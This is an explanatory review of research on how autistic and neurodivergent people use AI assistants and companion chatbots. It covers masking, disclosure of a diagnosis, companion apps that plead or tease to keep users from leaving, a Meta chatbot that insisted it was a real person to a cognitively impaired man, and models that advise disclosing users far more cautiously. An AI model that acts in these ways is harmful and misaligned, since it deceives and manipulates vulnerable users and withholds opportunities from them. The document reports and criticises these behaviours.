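Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards. They also don't count every use of an assistant's script as harmful. An autistic user who knows what they want to tell a landlord but struggles with the phrasing may get a message that expresses their wishes better than their own draft would. A script becomes a problem when the assistant decides what the user wants as well as how to say it.

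These studies offer little information about neurodivergent users. Liu and colleagues' questionnaires did not measure autism or ADHD, and Sharma and colleagues classified conversations by their content, not by the user's diagnosis. The main results of the other studies describe users as a whole. If 2 percent of Fang's 981 participants were autistic, about 20 autistic people would be spread over nine combinations of voice and topic, and even a large effect on them would barely change the average.

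### Lawsuits over autistic teenagers

Two lawsuits against the company behind Character.AI involve teenagers whose parents said they had autism diagnoses. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily. She said he had been diagnosed as a child with mild Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now include under autism. That December, the family of an autistic 17-year-old in Texas alleged that he had withdrawn from them after he began using the app. They also alleged that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm and described violence against parents as an understandable response to screen time limits.

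In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by families in several states, including Florida and Texas. The agreements came before any trial, so no court has decided whether the app caused the harm.

The Texas family described a boy who lost interest in the people around him, which resembles displacement. The order of events is unclear, since a teenager who is already struggling may use a companion more. Both cases involve minors and role-playing characters, so they are weak evidence about adults using a general assistant. But companies don't need proof of causation to stop a chatbot from responding to a distressed child in the ways the families described.

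### Is replacing people always a loss?

Most of this research treats more contact with people as a good outcome. But an autistic adult who has spent the day hiding their traits at work may reasonably want an evening when nobody expects anything of them. If they spend it talking to a chatbot about railway timetables, the chatbot may be replacing a book or a video game rather than time with a friend.

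Relief from anxiety is also worth having in itself. Meng and colleagues make this point, noting that anxiety is common among autistic children, and argue that designers should treat comfort and social skills as separate goals. A child who calms down in 20 minutes instead of 30 has gained something even if he never greets the guests. There is still a case for encouraging a five-year-old to spend time with other children, because he hasn't had much chance to find out whether he likes them. A 40-year-old's lower score for social motivation may simply reflect a preference, since they have had much longer to find out whether they enjoy company.

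Being alone also differs from being lonely. Liu and colleagues define loneliness as a feeling of isolation that doesn't depend on how many people someone knows. By that definition, a person with two friends who doesn't want a third doesn't have a problem that an assistant should try to solve. *Living with AI Companions* reports an average link between time spent with people in person and well-being, which may not hold for someone who finds company exhausting.

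But people can prefer machines for unhappy reasons. Someone who takes jokes literally may choose a chatbot because their colleagues laugh at them, and would rather talk to the colleagues if they were kinder. The chatbot didn't cause this, and taking it away would hurt the user, but the user's contentment with it is weak evidence that they want nothing else.

People also need accurate information to choose a machine's company over other people's. A user who lets a friendship lapse because they believed the assistant's "I'm always here for you" has given up a friend for something the company can't guarantee. Respecting a user's wish to be alone with a machine therefore gives developers a reason to be stricter about what the machine claims, as well as a reason not to push users towards company they haven't asked for.

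### Handing the user on to people

Some users do want help relating to people, and a developer can design an assistant to direct them toward others. Meng and colleagues suggest several ways a child's robot could do this. Its games could require a parent or sibling to take a turn. Each activity could end with a task such as telling a caregiver what the child noticed about a face. The robot could start a breathing exercise and let a parent take over, and its sessions could gradually get shorter. The family could also receive a weekly question about whether the child had used a skill with a person. The researchers based these ideas on problems with the Qrobot, but they couldn't change its software, so they have not tested the ideas.

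For adults, rehearsal seems the most promising way to carry comfort with an assistant over to people. Suppose someone dreads phoning their landlord about a broken boiler. The assistant can play the landlord, first cooperative, then distracted, then annoyed, and the user can practise until they are ready to call. The mood should vary because real landlords are less predictable than assistants, and a user who has practised only with a patient landlord may be unprepared. The user should also decide what counts as a good reply. Noora's users were graded on the style its researchers preferred, but someone calling about a boiler may want only to be clear.

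Rehearsal works best with an ending that the user and the assistant both know in advance. The assistant can say "We'll practise this three times, and then you can decide whether to call", and say when the third attempt is over. It doesn't need to invent an ending for an open conversation about trains, which has no natural finishing point. Meng and colleagues also suggest "benign pauses" that prompt a child to seek help from a person. Faking a pause or a fault with an adult would be deceptive, and a literal reader would have no reason to suspect it.

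A child's caregiver is already in charge, but an adult user should decide whether to involve someone else, who that is, and what that person sees. The user might choose a sister, a support worker or a friend from a chess club. The assistant can help write a message for the user to send. It shouldn't contact anyone on its own initiative just because the user seems isolated, since a relative or carer may be the person the user is trying to get away from.

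Wording matters as much here as in claims about feelings. "Consider reaching out to your support network" is hard to act on for someone who isn't sure what a support network is or whether they have one. "You said your sister helps with letters from the bank. Do you want to ask her about this one?" names a person and a task, and the user can say no. An assistant that added such a question to every reply would soon sound as if it wanted the user to leave, so it should ask when the user has mentioned wanting help or set a goal that involves other people.

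Developers could test these designs without taking anyone's assistant away. They could offer rehearsal with a planned ending to a random half of the users who ask for help with a difficult conversation, and give the other half the usual advice or a finished script. A month later, they could ask users in both groups whether the conversation happened, how it went and whether they would want to handle the next one themselves.

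## What do autistic users want, and should a disclosed diagnosis change the reply?

Autistic people who write online about chatbots mostly describe practical help, such as starting a task, wording an email or working out what a colleague meant. They tend to like direct, specific replies, but they disagree about whether a chatbot should advise them differently because they are autistic. In the main test of whether disclosure changes the advice, mentioning autism made chatbots more than twice as likely to recommend turning down an invitation. It is hard to infer from a diagnosis whether a particular person would want to go, so an assistant will usually do better to ask.

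### What people use ChatGPT for

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 Reddit, X and Tumblr posts about ChatGPT and autism, written between January 2023 and September 2025. They labelled each use or risk that self-identified autistic users described, and sorted the 239 labels for benefits into four themes.

| Use | Share of benefit codes | Example |
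|---|---|---|
| Translating between autistic and non-autistic styles | 36% | Turning an angry draft to a colleague into a polite request |
| Planning and getting started | 24% | Pasting in every outstanding task and asking which to do first |
| Exploring or affirming an autistic identity | 21% | Comparing their own experiences with the diagnostic criteria |
| Regulating emotion | 19% | Asking for help when overwhelmed in a public place |

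The shares count codes, so they don't show how many people used ChatGPT for each purpose.

One person told a chatbot that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and reported that the reply helped. Others liked being able to answer bluntly without offending anyone, or to work through difficult feelings without burdening the people they loved. In their posts, these users praised the chatbot's patience and neutrality more than its affection. An assistant could probably stop saying "I missed you" and still provide most of what they value.

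Dropping the endearments might not stop users from feeling close to the assistant, though. Some recognised their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's literal, orderly answers, and one called it "the first place that thinks in a way we do". For these users, a plain manner may itself suggest a mind like their own.

Ma and colleagues also found three kinds of risk. ChatGPT sometimes agreed with unfounded fears and poorly supported self-diagnoses. Some people came to depend on it to speak for them. Others felt that using it conflicted with their sense of justice because of its effect on the environment or on artists, and at least one stopped using it for such reasons. A developer can't resolve these objections by changing the assistant's character.

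The same use of an AI assistant can help one person and be risky for another. One user said they discovered through ChatGPT that they were autistic, a year before a professional confirmed it. Another warned people not to use it for diagnosis, saying it is built to agree with them.

### Masking

Masking, or hiding autistic traits, can involve forcing eye contact, rehearsing small talk or copying other people's expressions. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, cite research that describes it as suppressing one's own habits and compensating with learned ones. Masking may help a person gain acceptance but harm their mental health. They also cite the argument that masking is hardly a free choice, because people do it to cope with stigma.

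A chatbot can now do much of this work. One user in Ma's sample found ChatGPT so helpful with emails that they could no longer send one without it. The user called this the "ultimate masking", because algorithms were now dealing with people through them. For *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults, mostly autistic or with ADHD. Twelve of them described AI as a tool for masking.

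Ma and colleagues worry that people will lose the ability to write for themselves. The posts they studied can't establish that, because they include no measurements of anyone's writing before and after using AI. Users' reports of harm to their identity are easier to accept, since only they can say whether their emails still feel like their own.

Still, someone whose manager punishes blunt emails has a good reason to want a softer one. If an assistant refused to help because it considers masking harmful, the user would have to deal with the manager without that help. It could instead keep as much of the user's wording as possible and explain each change, so that the user can reject a line such as "No worries at all!" if they are worried.

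Rewriting an autistic person's message also means the recipient doesn't learn how that person communicates. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a note for the recipient, explaining that directness signals honesty, not aggression. *NeuroBridge* (2025) points out that most communication tools put the work of adapting on the autistic person. It goes further than a note and uses AI to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of expressing things, which fits the double empathy view.

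### Advice and company

In 2024, when chatbots were much weaker, JiWoong Jang and colleagues studied advice about communication at work. The autistic participants preferred a chatbot to a person working with the researchers, according to *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026). They liked the chatbot's structured answers, earnest tone and convenience. Specialists, however, warned that some of its advice could mislead or harm, and that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view.

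The participants' preferences in the study don't show whether the advice helped them at work, since people can prefer advice that is ineffective. In Carnegie Mellon University's *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues*, researcher Andrew Begel says ChatGPT is well suited in some ways, but poorly suited in others, to answering questions such as how to make friends at work.

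Later research found similar hopes and complaints. *Reimagining Support* surveyed 200 autistic adults about using AI to cope with negative self-talk. They thought AI could help them spot and reframe such thoughts, but doubted that it understood how neurodivergent people think. Practitioners who read sample replies found them wordy, vague and overwhelming. *Learning from Autistic Redditors* describes how some users customise their prompts to get clearer answers and scripts for social situations.

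A clear reply can also be warm. The autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted concise, concrete advice, but one said that "little comfort words aren't horrible". Another responded to a cold reply with a question about Spock, the unemotional half-alien in *Star Trek*, and the paper takes its title from that question. An assistant can say "That sounds like a hard day" without claiming to know exactly how the user feels.

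Some people also want company. Eight of Giri's 23 participants used AI as a substitute for human interaction, some of them to avoid burdening friends. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* quotes an autistic man who treats the companion app Paradot as "a training ground where I can feel safe". He uses it to talk about his neurodivergence, which he finds hard to discuss with people, and says it has given him more confidence in real conversations.

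*Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?*, a 2026 review by Hollis and co-authors in *AI & Society*, argues that autistic adults are often lonely because social settings exclude them, not because they lack interest in people. It accepts companion chatbots as temporary support but warns that badly designed ones could deepen isolation or dependence. *Empathic AI for Autism* adds that developers train empathic chatbots on norms of emotional expression that many autistic people don't share, so a chatbot may misjudge when a user needs comfort.

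The Canadian self-advocacy organisation Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario) wants chatbots out of autism therapy altogether. Its board argues in *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), published on 22 November, that these programs save therapy centres money while destroying the human connection that autistic children need most. The board describes children as young as three playing alone with an AI device while the therapist watches on monitors from another room. It also opposes AI friendships, on the principle that "People need people".

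The statement gives no source for how often such sessions happen, and an adult sat with the child in nearly all the robot trials. But the objection about money doesn't depend on trial results. A therapy centre would have even more reason to cut staff if a chatbot matched a therapist on a test of social skills.

The board and Hollis both blame much of the problem on how society treats autistic people, but they disagree about what a lonely person should do in the meantime. The board recognises that it's tempting to settle in with a phone after a loud, tiring day, and says technology can help autistic people find one another online. It doesn't discuss adults who use ChatGPT to plan a week or word a complaint, so its arguments apply more clearly to therapy and companions than to general assistants.

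### Who is missing

These accounts come mainly from people who write fluently and are comfortable with technology. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably leaves out non-speaking people and those with higher support needs. They also could not verify that the posters were autistic, or rule out that a chatbot had written some of the posts. Giri's participants were mostly between 18 and 34, lived in the United States and already used AI.

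People missing from these studies may well want different things. Simpler sentences may help someone with an intellectual disability but could seem patronising to a fluent writer. A keyword search would miss an autistic person who rarely mentions autism online. The researchers also didn't sort participants by how literally they read, so the preferences they report aren't specifically those of literal readers.

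### Telling a chatbot about autism

Users often mention their autism because they hope for advice that fits them better. Caleb Wohn, who is autistic, said that as a child he would have been tempted by advice from something that seemed objective (Petrova, 2026, *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*). He wanted to know how the answers would change if a child disclosed their autism.

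Wohn and colleagues began with twelve documented stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the introversion dilemma, a tired worker wonders whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. Six language models then each wrote 20 variations on every dilemma, for 120 scenarios per stereotype and 1,440 in total.

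The researchers first checked that the stereotypes could affect the models' advice in these scenarios. They told the models that the user had a trait, such as poor social skills, or its opposite, and the advice changed significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared the same scenarios with and without a sentence disclosing autism. Each model answered every scenario ten times under each of the four conditions, producing about 345,000 answers in total.

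Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. The largest shifts concerned social invitations.

| Model | Advised declining, autism not mentioned | Advised declining, autism disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44% | 75% |

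On average, the six models advised declining an invitation 35 percent of the time, rising to 74 percent when the user mentioned autism. Someone who followed this advice for ten such invitations would go to six or seven without mentioning autism, and to two or three after mentioning it. Each reply would look reasonable on its own, so the user would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

Disclosure also made the models' advice more cautious in other situations. Advice to stick with a familiar favourite instead of trying something new rose from 42 to 82 percent, advice to stay single or skip a date from 34 to 46 percent, and advice to avoid a confrontation from 36 to 43 percent. Disclosure made little difference when the user asked whether to tackle a hard intellectual problem, tell an awkward truth or point out someone's mistake.

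Stereotypes explain only part of this. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, recommended confrontation more often to users who described themselves as dangerous than to those who described themselves as calm. Both recommended it less often when users disclosed autism, which is the opposite of what would be expected if disclosure had made them treat the user as dangerous. A general tendency to protect anyone who seems vulnerable fits those results better.

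The models may also have inferred more from the disclosure than the user meant. When someone asks whether to go for drinks and adds that they are autistic, many listeners would assume they are hinting at a reason to stay home, but a person who communicates literally may only be stating a relevant fact. Wohn and colleagues did not include a neutral disclosure, such as being left-handed, which would have helped show how much of the shift was specific to autism.

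*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the stereotype explanation. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini play four characters working together, one of them autistic, in 120 simulations, and then interviewed the characters. The model tended to portray the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for making allowances. Because one model played every character, the study shows what that model associates with autism, but not how it would treat an actual user.

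Wohn's scenarios were artificial too, because the models had to pick one of two options and couldn't ask what the user wanted or suggest going for half an hour. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less cautious. The percentages also don't measure which advice was better, since a worker who is already exhausted may be right to go home, autistic or not.

### Protective or patronising?

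Wohn and colleagues then showed examples of the results to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. Two never used language models, so this small group includes people whom studies of users leave out.

The participants disagreed sharply. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and feared such advice could do harm. Another thought the same answer made some sense. A third welcomed the caution because they didn't want anyone to push them into burnout, while a fourth objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

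Wohn and colleagues call this the safety-opportunity paradox. The same advice may protect one person from an exhausting evening and lead another to lose a friendship, and the assistant can't tell from the diagnosis which person is asking.

Most of the participants would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about people. One planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. Others preferred to describe a relevant trait without mentioning autism, or to ask the question with and without the disclosure and compare the answers.

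Explanations changed some participants' minds. One had assumed from the charts that the model was being condescending, but became less critical after reading its explanation, which cited concern for the user's comfort. This is encouraging but also calls for care, because a model can produce a considerate explanation for almost any recommendation, and the explanation may not describe what actually changed the answer. A literal reader is especially likely to believe it.

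### Do detailed profiles and instructions help?

Gupta and Buryi wrote profiles of four imaginary users, rather than a one-line disclosure, and tested them on two newer models, a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The profiles covered autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD, and each listed the user's traits and preferred style of reply. The models answered 24 questions with no profile, with a profile, or with a profile and four added instructions, one of which was not to advise the user to mask.

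Two AI judges scored how strongly each of the 576 answers encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. Adding only a profile barely changed the scores, from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT. With the added instructions, they fell to 0.31 and 0.50. Disclosing a diagnosis evidently doesn't stop the models from coaching someone to act normal, but telling them to stop partly works. No neurodivergent people rated the answers, so we don't know whether users would have preferred the ones written with the added instructions.

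The change in style could help or mislead a literal reader. Answers averaged about two softening words, such as "maybe", "might" or "could", without a profile and fewer than 0.5 with one. Removing "maybe" from "Maybe you could email her" makes the suggestion clearer, but changing "She might be annoyed" to "She is annoyed" states a guess as fact. Gupta and Buryi counted both kinds of softening together, so we can't tell from their figures whether the answers became plainer or only more confident. The fully instructed answers were also about 22 percent longer, even though users complain of wordiness.

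A ban on masking advice can also override what the user asks for. In one test question, a worker whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Under the added instructions, both models rejected that goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Many people would welcome that, but someone who fears losing their job may also want the practical tips they asked for.

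### Four ways to adapt

A developer could have the assistant guess who is autistic, change its replies when a user discloses a diagnosis, ask users what they prefer, or write plainly for everyone.

| Approach | Accuracy | Privacy | Risk of stereotyping | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer a diagnosis from writing style | Poor | Worst, because it creates health information the user never gave | High, and the user can't see the guess to correct it | None, until the guess is wrong |
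| React to a disclosed diagnosis | Usually right about the diagnosis, poor on what the user needs | Depends on what the assistant stores | High in tests so far | One sentence |
| Ask about preferences | Best, if the user knows what they want | Good, since a user can name a need without a diagnosis | Low | Grows with every question |
| Give everyone plain language | Good for clarity, no help with personal advice | Best, because it needs no personal information | Low | None, though some users lose a style they enjoy |

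Inferring autism from a user's messages fails partly because most users aren't autistic. Suppose 2 percent of users are autistic, and a program detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 18 autistic people and 98 others, so about five in six of its guesses would be wrong. Real accuracy could easily be lower. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the writing of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI models. Some wrote full sentences and others only keywords, differences the researchers attribute to profession, preference and strategy. A program would also tend to miss people who mask their autistic traits well, including those who have a chatbot polish their messages.

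AI may be better at identifying autism in a proper assessment. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* describes a 2025 study in which an AI-assisted clinical interview matched or beat established rating scales for several conditions, including autism, though other teams have not yet replicated the result. People in such an interview know its purpose, but someone asking for a lasagne recipe has not agreed to be assessed. Even a correct diagnosis would not show whether that person reads literally, since most fluent autistic adults understand figures of speech.

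A disclosed diagnosis is different because the user has chosen to share it, and ignoring it could seem dismissive. The assistant can use it to decide what to ask about, but shouldn't assume it answers those questions. It should also tell the user what it will remember. One of Wohn's participants liked temporary chats because a disclosure there would not shape every later reply. Giri's participants knew the privacy risks but often disregarded them when upset, so a developer can't assume that someone who disclosed a diagnosis while upset wants the assistant to use it for years.

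Asking users works best when the question is specific and the answer will change the reply. Several of Wohn's participants wanted a menu where they could enter their own traits and goals. Wohn and colleagues also suggest a slider between comforting advice and encouragement to take risks. But someone who wants caution about a noisy party may want encouragement to apply for a job, so they would have to keep adjusting the slider. The researchers also acknowledge that people asking for help may not know which kind they need.

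The safest default is for the assistant to write plainly for everyone, because this protects people who never disclose anything, including those who don't know that they read literally. The assistant can still use a metaphor when the meaning is clear, and users who enjoy a more playful style can ask for it. When giving personal advice, the assistant also needs to ask questions.

### Should I go to the party?

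Suppose a user writes that they are autistic and that a friend from work has invited them to her birthday party on Saturday, then asks whether they should go.

An assistant that reacts to the diagnosis might reply that parties can be overwhelming and it's fine to stay home. That sounds kind, but the user hasn't said that parties overwhelm them. If the assistant ignores the diagnosis, it might say "Go, you'll have a great time!" It can't support that prediction, and a literal reader might rely on it.

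A better reply would be: "Do you want to go? If you do but something is putting you off, is it the noise, the people, how long to stay, or something else?" The examples make the question easier to answer than "How do you feel about it?" and would also suit someone who isn't autistic. To avoid a long series of questions, the assistant can add two provisional answers. If the user wants to see their friend but not stay long, they could go for an hour and tell her beforehand. If they don't want to go, they could write, "Thank you for inviting me. I won't be there, but I hope you have a good birthday." This avoids the conventional "I can't make it", which would be untrue if they could.

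Suppose the user answers that they like her and want to go, but the invitation says "7 till late" and they don't know when they are allowed to leave. Noise and crowds aren't the problem. The assistant can explain that "till late" usually means the party has no fixed end and guests may leave when they like. It can also suggest that the user arrive at half past seven, stay for an hour and say goodbye to her before leaving.

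Another autistic user might answer the same question by saying they have been out three nights this week, are exhausted, and would be going only because they feel guilty. The assistant can then help them decline.

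## What may the assistant say about its own feelings and promises?

An assistant can be kind while saying only things that are true when taken literally. It can welcome someone back, check what they meant and offer help the product can deliver, but it can't truthfully say that it needs them, missed them or is a real person. Experiments show that people keep chatting longer when an assistant pleads or teases as they say goodbye, but much less is known about the effect of gentler phrases. Nobody yet knows whether a language model feels anything, but a developer can write most of these sentences without settling that question.

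### Claims that make a chatbot seem human

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of wording that can make a program seem human. It draws on 395 replies, mostly from chatbots, that someone had publicly described as human-like or harmful. The table groups several of these types into five kinds of claim and adds whether a user could check each one.

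| Claim | Example from a real chatbot | Can the user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | "I felt hurt and angry by your actions and words" | No |
| Memory | "I will remember this conversation in a few months" | Partly, if the product shows what it has saved |
| Body | "I sit quietly for a while every day" | Usually, from general knowledge |
| Relationship | "You are one of my favorite users" | No, because other users' chats are private |
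| Commitment | "I will strive to be more thoughtful and accurate" | Only later, by seeing what it does |

An AI's claims about having a body are often the easiest to disbelieve. When one chatbot wrote "let's grab brunch", the user asked how an AI could do that. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that people may more readily believe claims about things a machine could plausibly do, such as a chatbot's statement that it had watched developers through their webcams. People may find "I missed you" more believable for the same reason, since they know that computers keep records and could suppose that one had noticed they were gone.

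A developer can't remove every human-like cue. DeVrio and colleagues argue that all language is human, so any program that uses it can seem human to someone. Even "I'm just a language model!" suggests something that can reflect on what it is. "I'm not sure" suggests the same, but it also usefully warns the user that an answer may be wrong. Literal readers need the assistant to stop making false claims, which is more achievable than removing every cue. An exclamation mark may make a chatbot seem livelier, but it isn't a false claim.

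DeVrio and colleagues also warn that calling emotional language "more human" implies that people who write unemotionally are less human. Some autistic users recognise their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's plain, orderly answers, so a developer who named a plain style "robot mode" would insult them.

### Experiments with human-like wording

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries. The researchers varied a chatbot's design and how sociably it talked. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more "humanlike" than the least human-like one. Changing only the design raised the rating by 0.20 points, and changing only the sociability raised it by 0.18, so the two effects roughly added up. The effects on engagement and trust differed between countries.

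Participants did not rate the most human-like version as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. This suggests that a developer can make an assistant friendlier without convincing most people that it has a mind. But an average can hide a few people who react strongly. If one user in 30 raised their rating of the chatbot's consciousness by two points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by only 0.07, probably too little for this experiment to detect. The result also may not apply to direct claims such as "I missed you", which are different from a sociable manner.

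An assistant's claims to be bored or curious can affect who seems to control the conversation. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a chatbot companion with conversational goals they didn't know about. When Day wrote things like "I'm getting bored, let's switch topics", participants felt it was deliberately taking over. When it kept asking about their feelings, some felt pushed. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this came from the wording.

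Telling an autistic user with an intense interest that the assistant is bored would be particularly harmful. Many autistic people have heard this from others, and a user who believed it might apologise and stop talking about what they enjoy.

The emotionally engaging voice in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw their companion chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. But they didn't assign anyone to see it that way, so something else about those participants could explain the link.

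### Pleading at goodbye

Companion apps make some of their strongest claims when a user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

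About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which friends also say to each other. More seriously, about 80 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and about 50 described the chatbot holding the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, and they could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such reply in an imaginary exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

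| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Likely to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

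All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio is large because so few people wrote anything after a plain goodbye. The most effective reply added only about three messages and 82 seconds. The plain reply was curter in the second experiment than in the first, but this can't explain why pleading put people off far more than the promise of "one more thing".

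The analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity about "one more thing", not because they were enjoying themselves. It also suggested that anger led people to write back but not to stay longer. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 43 percent of people answered politely and 75 percent repeated that they were leaving. One person told a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

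Guilt explained none of the extra messages, but participants had spent only 15 minutes with Jessie. De Freitas argues, according to the HBS AI Institute, that companions which appear to need care can make users feel responsible for them. That feeling may take months of conversation to develop. The experiments didn't measure how literally people read, so they can't show whether literal readers are more likely to stay.

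The promise of "one more thing" may be the hardest tactic for a company to notice. It kept people longest and made them no more likely to say they would leave the app, so complaints and cancellations might not reveal a problem. It also misleads users who take it literally, because in the experiment the researchers scripted the line in advance and the model composed the "one more thing" only if the user replied.

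*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers, advises developers to let conversations end naturally and to avoid implying that an AI has needs the user must satisfy. An assistant that says "Goodbye. Have a good evening" follows both pieces of advice. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps, so their rates don't show that general assistants such as ChatGPT plead with users.

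### A chatbot that said it was real

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, set off to visit a woman who didn't exist. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), reports that he had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot, on Facebook. He had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening.

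The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting. He told it about his stroke and his confusion, and asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code. He fell while hurrying to catch a train on the evening of 25 March, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

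Meta had disclosed that Billie was an AI in a notice at the top of the chat, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. When Wongbandue asked a direct question, the chatbot contradicted these labels, and he believed it.

Wongbandue's daughter thinks he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. Nobody can know that, but he kept asking, so the answer clearly mattered to him. Horwitz saw internal Meta rules that did not prohibit chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Meta's chatbots were still doing both.

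His confusion came from cognitive impairment, so the case is weak evidence of how autistic adults would respond. Many people who take words literally understand what a chatbot is. But a rule that an assistant must never claim to be human when someone sincerely asks would protect both groups, and the assistant wouldn't have to work out who was vulnerable.

### "Do you love me?"

An assistant can easily answer "Are you a real person?" truthfully, but a question about love is harder because it seems to depend on whether a language model can feel. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, or able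 to feel.

The assistant could flatly deny having feelings: "No. I'm a program and I have no feelings." Luccioni and Marcus take this view in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, written when GPT-4 was new, saying that chatbots "don't love you back" and "aren't even a little bit sentient". Advocates writing to California legislators about a 2026 chatbot bill likewise say that a chatbot doesn't feel the sympathy it expresses (the University of San Diego hosts their letter). This answer would at least be clear to a literal reader.

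Showing that a chatbot doesn't love someone is much easier than showing that it feels nothing. When people say someone loves them, they usually mean that the person thinks about them when they are apart and cares about them in particular. An ordinary chat assistant does nothing on the user's behalf between messages, and would reply in much the same way to anyone who had written the same things. Its developer can therefore deny that it loves the user without deciding whether it is sentient. But a developer that is unsure whether its assistant is sentient can't honestly have it say it has no feelings at all.

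A blunt denial may also hurt. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) warns that a chatbot may deepen users' isolation if it rejects them for wanting more than it was designed to offer. The warning is based on teenagers' posts, not on a test of different replies, but it is a good reason for the assistant to say something kind after the denial.

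The assistant could also express uncertainty by saying, "I don't know whether I have feelings." This is close to Anthropic's position, but a user who hopes for a yes may hear "maybe". DeVrio and colleagues quote a Character.AI chatbot that said "i might not be truly sentient, I am not quite sure", which sounds like a person wondering about themselves. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it learned to make them from human writing and further training. The answer "Researchers disagree about that, and what I say can't settle it" is more accurate and gives less impression of a hidden inner life.

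The assistant could instead describe what it does: "I'm trained to reply warmly, and I use what you've told me to choose my words." This is true whether or not models can feel. But it doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, and some people may find it disappointing. When Yun and colleagues showed participants the instructions behind Day, some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted.

When a literal reader asks whether the assistant loves them, it should answer first and then give a reason: "No. Loving someone includes thinking about them when they aren't there, and I don't do that. You can still talk to me about what happened today." Suleyman could accept this answer, and so could someone who thinks models may have feelings. A product that works on tasks between conversations would need a different reason. The assistant can leave the debate about sentience until the user asks.

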